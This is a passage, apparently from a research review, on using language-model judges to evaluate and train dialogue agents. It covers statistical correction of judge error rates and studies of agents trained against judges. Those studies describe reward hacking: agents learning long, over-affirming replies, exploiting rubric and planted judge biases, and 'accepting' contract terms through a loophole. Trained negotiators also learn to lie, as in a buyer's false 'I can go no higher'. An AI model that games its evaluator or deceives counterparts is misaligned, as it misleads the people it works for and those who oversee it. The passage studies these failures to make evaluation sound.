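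Recorded outcomes can also be wrong if the rules used to score them are flawed. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), people reviewed 120 difficult cases in which agents called software tools, and corrected the program's score in 35 of them, mostly because the program was too strict about the order or format of the calls. For example, a program might fail an agent that gets a customer the right refund through an unexpected sequence of steps, though most people would call that a success. The judges' ranking by agreement with people correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking by agreement with the program.

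### Correcting an observed success rate

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true success rate from the share of dialogues that it accepts. Medical researchers have used the same method since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. With a true success rate θ, sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀, the expected observed rate p is

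p = q₁·θ + (1 − q₀)·(1 − θ)

The first term is the successes that the judge recognises, and the second is the failures that it wrongly accepts. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, and it accepts 60% of an agent's dialogues. The estimated true rate is (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.85, or about 59%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. For a weak agent with a true success rate of 20%, the same judge would accept 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 27% of dialogues, with false positives inflating the success rate by about a third. Readers cannot correct PPDPP's published success rates this way because an F1 score alone isn't enough for the calculation.

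*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that researchers have to estimate the two error rates from labelled examples, which makes the corrected success rate uncertain too. If the specificity of 0.90 came from a judge correctly rejecting 18 of 20 failures, its 95% interval would run from about 0.70 to 0.97. With an observed success rate of 60%, the corrected estimate could then range from 46% to 62%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

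The correction becomes very unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this, and Im's main judge is an extreme example. Its sensitivity of 0.985 and specificity of 0.077 give a denominator of 0.063, so a chance rise of one percentage point in the share of dialogues it accepts raises the corrected success rate by 16 points.

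There is also nothing to correct when a monitoring system never reports a failure, because an observed failure rate of zero doesn't show how many defects the system misses. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined a deployed food-ordering agent whose automatic quality check raised no alarm in 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. The judge may have noticed some of these defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it had written notes about possible bugs in 125, mostly about orders or shopping carts, but its form had no category for such problems, so it recorded nearly all of them under "brand voice". The automatic check didn't use the judge's scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests.

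### Comparing agents with different kinds of failure

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled sample as on the conversations researchers want to score. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measured a judge's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 labelled pairs of reviewers' comments, then applied them to 65,704 pairs. The assumption is reasonable if the labelled pairs are typical of the rest.

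Relying on a judge's scores is much riskier when the conversations come from different agents. In Advani's data, false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. A judge that accepts confident claims of success will probably have a much higher false positive rate for Qwen than for GPT-5.2.

The next table uses invented numbers to show what can go wrong. The judge recognises 95% of both agents' successes, but agent B is more likely than agent A to claim success when it has failed. Researchers have measured the judge's error rates only on agent A.

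| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Failures that the judge accepts | 10% | 40% |
| Observed success rate | 52.5% | 62% |
| Success rate after correction with agent A's error rates | 50% | 61% |

The worse agent still scores 11 points higher after the correction. A larger sample of agent A's conversations would make the estimate for agent B more precise but no more accurate. With agent B's own specificity of 0.60, the formula gives the right answer: (0.62 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 40%.

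Researchers therefore need labelled conversations from each agent they compare, which they can use to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes another method, which takes the success rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates in the full set and in that sample. If people found that 50% of the labelled conversations succeeded, and the judge accepted 58% of those conversations and 62% of the full set, the simplest version gives 50 + (62 − 58) = 54%.

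Either method requires more labeling to compare agents, because each new agent needs its own labels and 50 per agent leave a wide margin of error. An agent also needs new labels after training. If training changes how it fails, error rates from the old conversations may no longer apply to the new ones.

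## What happens when agents are trained against a judge

Training against a judge changes how an agent fails, making the failures that the judge mistakes for successes more common. A judge's false positive rate is an average over all the kinds of failure in a set of conversations. In an invented example, 95% of an agent's failed negotiations end in an obvious breakdown, which the judge mistakes for a deal 2% of the time. The other 5% end in a counter-offer that sounds like an acceptance, which the judge mistakes for a deal 80% of the time. Overall, it accepts 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 5.9% of the failures, which looks low.

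About two thirds of these undeserved rewards go to the misleading counter-offer, so training makes it more common. Once 60% of failures end that way, the false positive rate is 0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 48.8%, even though the judge has not changed.

### A social agent that GPT-4 overrated

The clearest evidence from dialogue comes from SOTOPIA's role-plays. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on conversations that GPT-4 had selected by its 0-to-10 goal score. Mistral first imitated high-scoring conversations between two copies of GPT-4, then the top fifth of its own conversations on each task. This method, filtered fine-tuning, is gentler than reinforcement learning because the model only copies good examples and no update pushes it away from bad ones.

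GPT-4 and human raters then scored the same 28 conversations for each agent, all from the 14 hard scenarios with GPT-3.5 as the partner.

| Agent | GPT-4's goal score | Human goal score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own best conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
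| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 rated the fully trained agent almost as highly as GPT-4 itself, but human raters put it about a point behind. The agent's gain over the untrained model was 2.46 points by GPT-4's scores and 1.40 by human scores, a little over half as much. The human raters also found the trained agent much more believable and better at maintaining relationships, so the training did help.

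With only 28 conversations per agent, some of these differences are uncertain. The human scores for the trained agent and GPT-4 do not differ significantly (p = 0.21). When GPT-4 scored a larger set of 140 conversations, the trained agent was further behind GPT-4, at 5.34 against 5.92, so the near-tie was partly luck. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.76 for the untrained model to 0.58 for the fully trained one, but with so few conversations, that drop could be chance. The difference in the last column is more convincing because it grew at every stage of training.

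Most of the difference appeared when Mistral imitated GPT-4. GPT-4 may give higher scores to conversations in its own style, but it overrated its own conversations by only 0.64 points. An agent trained on unselected GPT-4 conversations would help separate the effect of imitation from that of selection, but the paper doesn't include one.

Human raters also scored how well the partner, GPT-3.5, achieved its own goal. It scored 2.98 against the untrained agent, 3.64 against GPT-4 and 5.55 against the fully trained agent, which was more than the trained agent achieved for itself. Wang, Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the trained agent more often reached agreements that satisfied both sides. The agent may also have learned to give way, which would lose it money in a price negotiation.

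Reinforcement learning on the same test bed gave a similar result. The advantage of Yu and colleagues' turn-level method over an earlier one was about half as large in human ratings as in GPT-4's ratings.

### Testing an agent with the judge that trained it

The problem in SOTOPIA-π showed up only in the human ratings. PPDPP's success rates can't show whether it has a similar problem, because Deng and colleagues used the same judge for training and testing, so the evaluation is circular. TRIP, DPDP and LDPP mostly use the same setup.

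The human evaluations of PPDPP, DPDP and LDPP don't settle the question, because people only chose between different systems' conversations. None of the evaluations compared an agent before and after reinforcement learning, and someone can prefer one conversation to another without judging that it solved the patient's problem.

Some results with GPT-5 show how misleading circular scores can be. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models using GPT-5's scores as the reward, as a baseline for their own method. They also used GPT-5 to score the results on translation and chat. For translation, they also reported BLEU, which counts how many words and short phrases match a reference translation.

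| Model and test set | GPT-5's score, before and after | BLEU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, FLORES | 77.3 → 82.5 | 21.0 → 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WMT24 | 79.2 → 84.4 | 26.4 → 26.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, FLORES | 84.0 → 89.8 | 28.5 → 28.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, WMT24 | 84.5 → 88.9 | 32.5 → 32.6 |

When the reward included GPT-5's score, that score rose by about five points everywhere, while BLEU hardly moved. The translations may still have become better, since BLEU is crude and can miss real improvements. But when the reward included BLEU instead, Llama's BLEU on FLORES rose by 5.6 points and its score from GPT-5 fell by 6.6.

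Llama's chat score also rose by 2.4 points after training on GPT-5's scores, and its answers across all the tests became a third longer. GPT-5 was the only judge of the chats, so the score can't show whether a person would have liked them better.

Some of the gains appeared on a test scored by a program rather than a language model. With GPT-5 as the training judge, Llama's share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 60.5% to 72.0%. But on a harder mathematics set, its score fell from 49.8% to 43.2%.

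### Long, repetitive and over-affirming replies

Models trained against a judge can get worse at conversation while their rewards rise. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained Qwen2.5 3B to write the next line of an everyday conversation as a person would. A separate copy of the model judged each line against what the person had actually said, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information.

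The researchers had checked both criteria beforehand. On each, Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with human ratings at above 0.5, and the small judge's scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5. They dropped two other criteria, intention and style, because even Claude's scores on these agreed poorly with human ratings. The small judge therefore looked acceptable, but a modest correlation with Claude, whose own correlation with human ratings was modest, guarantees very little agreement between the small judge's scores and those ratings.

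During training, the reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 if the model reasoned before it replied. Two people compared 100 replies from each model with the real human replies, without knowing which was which. The untrained model won 36.5% of the comparisons, and the judge-trained models won none. A model trained directly to imitate the human replies won 47.25%, close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation.

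The judge-trained models wrote long replies, reaffirmed what the other speaker had said, asked needless questions and repeated recent lines. Sometimes they offered several alternative replies at once. The criterion for complete information probably encouraged this, because a reply that covers more points is more likely to include whatever the real reply included. Gandhi and colleagues stopped some of the simpler habits with filters and a reward based on length, but other habits replaced them. All of these habits worked less well when Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge, but it was too expensive to use in training.

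A model this small is a weak judge, and sounding like a person is a different goal from closing a deal. Still, an agent that constantly affirms what the other person says could easily score well with a judge that looks for signs that a patient feels better.

Exploits can also take other forms. In emotional support, DPDP's search found two-turn conversations that its judge accepted as cures. In tutoring, some of Macina and colleagues' tutors had students repeat the answer so that it would appear in the students' own words.

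### Better bargaining, less honesty

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward bad behaviour. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models bargained in free text and were trained with reinforcement learning to maximise their own utility. Training made both buyers and sellers better at bargaining and less honest. Deception was not part of the reward, and keeping the trained model close to the original did not prevent the dishonesty. When buyers and sellers were trained together, their combined welfare fell.

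The reward in that experiment was utility itself, so a judge's errors did not cause the dishonesty. A judge that checks only for a deal and a price creates the same incentive. If the television's buyer invents another seller who is asking $200, and the real seller matches that price, the judge correctly reports a deal at a good price, so detecting deals more accurately would not discourage the lie.

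A judge can look for dishonesty if prompted to. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, an ordinary prompted judge could detect the deception. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), a third model reads the finished negotiation and works out each side's reward and several measures of deception. But once such a measure becomes part of the reward, the agent may learn to deceive in ways the measure misses.

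Training can also make an agent accept deals too readily. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that imitation taught negotiators to be selective, but later reinforcement learning biased them towards closing deals. A reward that is the same for every deal would probably cause this, since it gives the agent no reason to refuse a bad one. PPDPP's buyers instead came to make fewer deals at better prices, because their reward depended on the price.

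### Which mistake an agent finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses that an agent never exploits. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the agent produces it and the judge then accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N · p · FPR

Here N is the number of responses in each training step, p is how often the agent produces the pattern before training, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards for the pattern in one step. The following table shows the exposure for an invented bargaining agent that holds 256 conversations per step.

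| Pattern in a failed negotiation | Agent produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing an agreement that the seller never gave | 4% | 30% | 3.1 |
| A friendly goodbye with no price agreed | 10% | 5% | 1.3 |
| A counter-offer that sounds like an acceptance | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

The agent will probably learn to announce false agreements first, because they earn more rewards than saying goodbye, which is more common, or making a counter-offer, which fools the judge more often. An audit of the judge alone would have suggested counter-offers instead.

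Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5 1.5B as the agent and seven judges, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. They studied fourteen patterns of worthless answer, including lone symbols, gibberish, bare claims that the answer is correct and text that imitates a system message. The untrained agent almost never produced these patterns (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the answers. They rotated these shares among the patterns so that how often the agent produced a pattern didn't depend on how often the judge accepted it.

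The agent came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only six of these runs and was the most frequent in only two. In five, it ranked highest on neither measure.

Two further tests support exposure, the product of frequency and false positive rate, as a better predictor than either factor alone. In six runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure favoured one and either frequency or false positive rate favoured the other. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six. In four more runs, they used a rule to block one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of the four.

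The prediction applies only to the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. In the invented example, once most of the agent's conversations contain a false agreement, that trick no longer scores above the group's average, but the counter-offer still can if the agent hasn't stopped using it.

### Why hard tasks are more dangerous

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, and in none of the 12 with easy ones. The untrained agent solved 16.6% of the hard problems and 76.1% of the easy ones. Group-relative training can explain the difference. With eight attempts per problem, of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted attempt gets a standardised score of

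√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts the exploit and rejects all seven honest attempts, the share of attempts accepted, q, is 1/8 and the exploit scores about 2.5. If it also accepts six of the honest attempts, q is 7/8 and the exploit scores about 0.35. On average, an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones, though the two sets of problems differed somewhat in their sources, which may have contributed to the gap.

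This could cause trouble when agents are trained in dialogue with demanding simulated users. If a simulated seller almost never agrees, a conversation that the judge mistakes for a deal may be the only one in its group scored as a success.

### From mathematics to dialogue

Lyu and colleagues' result would apply to dialogue only under certain conditions. Most of their patterns were fixed pieces of text that replaced the whole answer, so the team could measure in advance how often each judge accepted them. Whether a false announcement of agreement fools a judge depends on the rest of the negotiation, so researchers would have to estimate the acceptance rate from many conversations. That rate could also change as the agent learned to phrase the announcement better.

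The simulated user also matters, because the judge will probably notice if the seller replies that there was no such agreement. Researchers would therefore need to measure the pattern with the same simulated user they plan to use in training. If the judge gives ten answers and all must be "deal", as in PPDPP, the acceptance rate also has to measure how often all ten are "deal", not how often a single answer is.

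The agent must also be able to learn the pattern. PPDPP's planner can exploit the judge through its choice and order of strategies, but it can't develop deceptive phrases because it doesn't write the messages. Agents whose wording changes in training, such as those trained on SOTOPIA, have many more ways to exploit the judge.

Even if all this holds, a method based on known patterns cannot predict an exploit that nobody has thought of. The planted patterns were also crude, and the researchers saw no exploitation within 300 steps without planting them. Gandhi and colleagues' models developed their bad habits without planted patterns, perhaps because long, agreeable replies are much closer to what language models already write.

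### Do stronger judges help?

In general they do, although the evidence again comes mostly from mathematics. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small agents on GSM8K against judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Most dialogue judges also have no correct answer to consult. The next table shows the results for the smaller agent, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which solved 33% of the test problems before training. Wang set the judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

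| Judge | AUROC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Agent's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
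| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Every judge became much less reliable as the agent adapted to it. Even the best one ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers, up from one in six. Training against weak judges did the most damage. The agent trained against OLMo 2 1B almost stopped solving problems, while the judge accepted nearly everything the agent wrote. A judge's size alone was a poor predictor of its reliability, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted between 47% and 89% of wrong answers late in training.

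Training against the best judge neither lowered nor raised the agent's accuracy. Across all 12 pairs of agent and judge, average accuracy never rose more than four percentage points above its starting level. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger agent gained 5.4 points, so it could have learned more from a better reward. The smaller agent made no detectable gain even with the correct answers, so the table is better evidence that weak judges do harm than that judges kept the agents from improving.

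Many of the wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent. One solution for adding up three people's drawings was correct until the final addition, which gave 31 instead of 41. Negotiations can fail in the same way, as when both parties in Schneider and colleagues' study named the same price for a car but each expected the other to pay it.

In Wang's data, the 0.5B agent fooled its 3B judge about three and a half times sooner than the 1.5B agent fooled its 7B judge, although the gap in ability between agent and judge was larger in the first pair. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more than the gap, contrary to what some researchers suspect. But 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations confidently.

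A judge can also be more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. On the hard problems, the agent exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run, because the more accurate judge accepted worthless answers more often. A far larger judge, Qwen3.6 35B, rejected nearly all of the fourteen patterns but accepted a single symbol as an answer on 85% of problems.

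An agent's true performance can collapse even when the judge sees the correct answer, as happened in a GSM8K run in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). The researchers prevented the collapse by changing the training rule to avoid solutions where small changes to the agent make a large difference to the reward, and the agent then improved with the same judge.

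### Judges with a list of criteria

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that it checks one by one. A rubric makes each question the judge answers narrower, but the agent can still exploit those answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS 120B. Three frontier models checked the verdicts but supplied no rewards.

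On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly accepted about 10% of all criteria and the strong judge about 5%. During training, the researchers looked only at criteria that the agent's judge newly marked as satisfied. With the weak judge, the share of these that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end roughly two thirds of the agent's apparent gains were false. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

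The same split appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The agent trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the agent trained against the strong judge kept improving and finished at 0.316. This is one of the better examples of sound training with a judge, although the strong judge made errors throughout.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In about a third of the errors, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In another third, it gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied. In the rest, it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but missed the specific point. All three could easily occur in dialogue. A judge might accept a deal when the parties have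 agreed on the price but not on delivery, or infer from a patient's thanks that the problem is solved.

A strong judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained agent's answers, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained answers were more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that better verification alone does not ensure better answers.

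In most such studies, nobody knows exactly which biases the judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained one of four chosen features: particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for itself or a fixed format. They tested each bias on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with Qwen3 4B as the agent.

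The agent exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. In the other two, it did not learn to add blessings in the instruction tasks or to use the fixed format in the health answers, probably because it rarely produced these features there. This fits the idea of exposure, since a bonus has no effect on a feature that never appears.

On the health questions, training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, so a rubric and a good judge can produce a real improvement. With a bonus for particular words or for blessings, the scores were 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, so the agent lost much of the gain but still scored higher than before training. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

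The agent began to exploit some biases much sooner than others. It took about 70 steps to start exploiting blessings in the health answers, but more than 450 to exploit self-praise in either task. The researchers attribute this to how often a feature appears in good answers compared with bad ones early in training. Features that tend to accompany good answers spread along with them, while self-praise was more common in bad answers. There were only six cases, but the explanation suggests a risk for dialogue. Words of thanks and agreement usually accompany real deals, so an agent would be rewarded for them from the start and could later learn to use them without a deal.

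General benchmarks may not show the damage if another language model does the scoring. The agent that learned to praise itself on the instruction tasks scored 23.7 on a separate test of instruction following, while the agent trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the self-praising agent scored slightly higher than the other agent, 10.5 against 8.5.

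## Checks that do not depend on the judge

An agent can exploit a judge only on questions that the judge decides. Ordinary code can answer some of these questions instead, such as whether two parties have agreed or whether a refund appears in the database. These checks have errors and loopholes too, but a developer can usually find and fix the faulty rule.

### Offers and acceptances in a fixed format

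The simplest change is to bring back the formal moves of the older negotiation datasets. Each turn then has a free-text message and a separate action, and only the action counts. TERMS-Bench, the benchmark in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), works this way. A language model plays the buyer or the seller and haggles over a single price. On every turn it writes a message and chooses to offer, accept or reject, naming a price if it makes an offer. Accepting always means accepting the other side's latest price, so code can determine whether there is a deal and at what price.

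The other party's decisions come from a program with a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining style. It never accepts an offer beyond its limit. Within the limit, it is more likely to accept if the offer is good or the deadline is close. GPT-5.2 puts each move into words only after the program has chosen it.

Because the researchers know both sides' limits, they can calculate how much of the available gain a model obtained. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $70 gives the buyer 30/40, or 75%. With failed negotiations counted as zero,

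overall share = deal rate × average share per deal

The table shows results for negotiations in which a deal was possible. The last row shows a simple rule that uses no language model. With each offer, it moves 30% of the remaining distance towards its limit.

| Agent | Deal rate | Share per deal | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
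| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

Even with perfect deal detection, ranking by deals would put the fixed rule level with Doubao and slightly above Claude Opus 4.6, although Claude gained almost twice as much as the rule. Each model also played 600 negotiations in which no price could satisfy both sides. Twelve of the 13 models made no deals in these, and the other made one.

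This precision makes the conversation less natural. The formulas that control the program's decisions use prices, timing and its hidden traits, so neither a good argument nor a lie can win a better price. TERMS-Bench can therefore test whether a model makes sensible offers but not whether it is persuasive. The program's words did affect the models, however. All 13 obtained a share that was 0.009 to 0.063 smaller when its messages revealed its attitude. Zhang and colleagues think friendly wording led the models to concede too much.

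A negotiator's message can also contradict the action submitted with it. In one negotiation from a study described below, the seller writes "Let's meet at $35" but submits a rejection. Any human reader would see an offer of $35, but under the rules a rejection contains no formal offer, so the buyer had nothing to accept.

Designers also need a fallback rule for actions that the code cannot read. They can end the negotiation and count it as a failure, which teaches the format quickly but can make a good negotiator look bad because of untidy formatting. A gentler option is to make a small deduction from the score. The two studies in the next part use different rules.

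### Rewards calculated from the deal

Once the code knows the terms of a deal, it can also calculate the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer this way, starting from a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. It bargained over 802 Amazon products with an untrained copy of the same model. The buyer has a private budget B and the seller a private cost C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer earns

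reward = (B − P) / |B − C|

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Failing to agree earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends with a reward of −1. The program also blocks any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer can't profit from a seller that forgets its limit.

In one example, the buyer has $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. A deal at $30 gives the buyer a reward of (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24) = 0.79, and a deal at $56 gives a reward of 0. When the budget is below the seller's cost, every possible deal has a negative reward and the buyer does best to walk away.

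The researchers tested the buyers on 128 new products, four times each:

| Buyer | Reward | Deal rate | Offers over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B after training | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 30B before training | 0.013 | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion parameters | 0.342 | 91.2% | 0.2% |

The seller in this test was the same model as in training. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408. GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by a similar proportion, to 0.182, so the drop is probably due more to GPT-5.4 being a tougher seller than to the trained buyer being unfamiliar with it.

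Training also changed what the buyer said. Before training, it opened at $50 for the cologne, then truthfully told the seller that $56 was its maximum, and paid $56. After training, it opened at $10, went up to $25, and then wrote, "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer." In its private reasoning in the same turn, it had mentioned its $56 budget. The seller accepted $30.

Liu and colleagues present this as skilled persuasion, but the statement is false, even if many people would accept such a bluff in haggling. The reward has no term for honesty. One pair of transcripts doesn't show how common such statements became, but honesty also declined under a similar reward in *Used Car Salesbots?*, so the example is unlikely to be a fluke.

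Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers on contracts with seven to ten terms. In a car sale, these include the price, the interior and a service plan. A program gives each contract a value U for the seller, from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best. The negotiation can last 12 rounds, and the reward is

r = (U if there is a deal, −0.3 if not) − 0.05 · (share of the seller's turns that the code cannot read) − 0.05 · max(0, n − 9) / 3

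where n is the number of rounds. Suppose the seller closes a deal worth 0.60 in the eleventh round, and one of its 11 turns was unreadable. Its reward is 0.60 − 0.005 − 0.033, or about 0.56. The deductions are too small to matter much beside the value of the contract. There is no reward for single turns.

Even a calculated reward reflects the designer's choices. Here the worst contract earns 0 and failure earns −0.3, so the seller should accept any contract rather than none. A company that trained its sales agent on this reward would have to make sure that even the worst possible contract was acceptable. In contrast, Liu and colleagues' buyer earns 0 for walking away and can earn a negative reward by accepting a deal.

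The researchers trained four sizes of Gemma 4 and tested them against two buyers they had not trained with, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The scores below are the average value of the contract, with −0.3 for each failure:

| Seller | Before training | Standard learning rate, 104 steps | Three times the rate, 56 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 4, 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
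| Gemma 4, 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

Larger models gained more at the standard rate, but the 4.5B model gained the most at the higher rate, so its small gain at the standard rate was at least partly due to tuning. The two smaller models also differ in architecture from the two larger ones, and the researchers trained each version only once, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. As sellers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.515 and 0.504, about the same as the trained 4.5B model.

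Much of the sellers' improvement came from the buyers' losses. At the standard rate, these losses equaled 88% of the 12B seller's gain and 93% of the 31B seller's. At the higher rate, the share fell to about half, because the sellers also found contracts that were better for the two sides combined.

One seller learned to exploit its training partners even though a formula, not a judge, set its reward. Tabacof and Joglekar trained the 2.3B model against buyers from the GPT family at ten times the standard learning rate. Its score rose to 0.473, apparently the best result for that size, but it gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6 Terra and had no detectable gain against Claude Sonnet 5. In failed negotiations, it repeated the same refusal to concede turn after turn. Over 90% of its messages contained stray pieces of code, and some had unfilled blanks such as "specializing in [mention your specialty]".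 The reward formula was correct, but stubbornness worked better against the GPT buyers than against Claude.

The training program also had a loophole that let a seller "accept" terms the buyer had never offered. If the seller listed contract terms while accepting, the program applied them before closing the deal. The test program ignored these terms. In the tests, the seller with the tenfold rate tried to change the contract this way in 56% of its acceptances, compared with at most 10% for any other seller.

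A bug in an earlier version of the test program was more serious. It deleted the seller's messages before the buyer could read them and allowed only half the intended number of turns. Fixing these and some smaller problems changed scores by up to about 0.4, far more than any effect in the table. The published results all come from the corrected program, but the bug is a good reason to read transcripts even when code does all the scoring.

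### Comparing the database with the expected result

In customer service, the outcome is usually a change in a database. For each retail or airline task, τ²-bench stores the actions that a correct agent would take. After the conversation, a program carries out these actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database as the agent left it. If a customer wants to return a lamp and keep a desk, an agent fails if it returns both or only claims to have processed the return, even if the conversation was pleasant.

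The comparison works best when there is exactly one right result. Suppose a customer would take any morning flight under $300, and two flights qualify. If the stored solution books one of them, an agent that books the other fails. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct database is unchanged, so an agent that misunderstood the customer and did nothing can wrongly pass. A separate rule checks whether the agent gave the customer certain required information, but it can't detect every false or confusing statement.

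These errors are common enough to matter, but the human readers in Im's study agreed with the benchmark's record far more often than with the judge. Developers can also correct a task once they find a second acceptable answer, and the fix applies to every later test.

In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that operate software through its screens, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also think that rewards based on observable evidence, such as a confirmed database transaction, are easier to audit than human preference labels. But they don't assume that such rewards are complete or impossible to game.

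### A judge that can only adjust the score

Sometimes no program can measure everything that matters. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that phones hotel managers for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, and asks them to lower their room prices. The agent has to sound natural, follow a set procedure and avoid mixing up several prices. The managers also can't be expected to submit formal offers.

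The researchers' training method, REPO, combines three scores for each reply. The main score M comes from a trained reward model, which they fitted to 6,632 preference examples. A prompted judge and a set of fixed rules supply two further scores. Their sum, E, is limited to the range from −100 to 100, and the reward is

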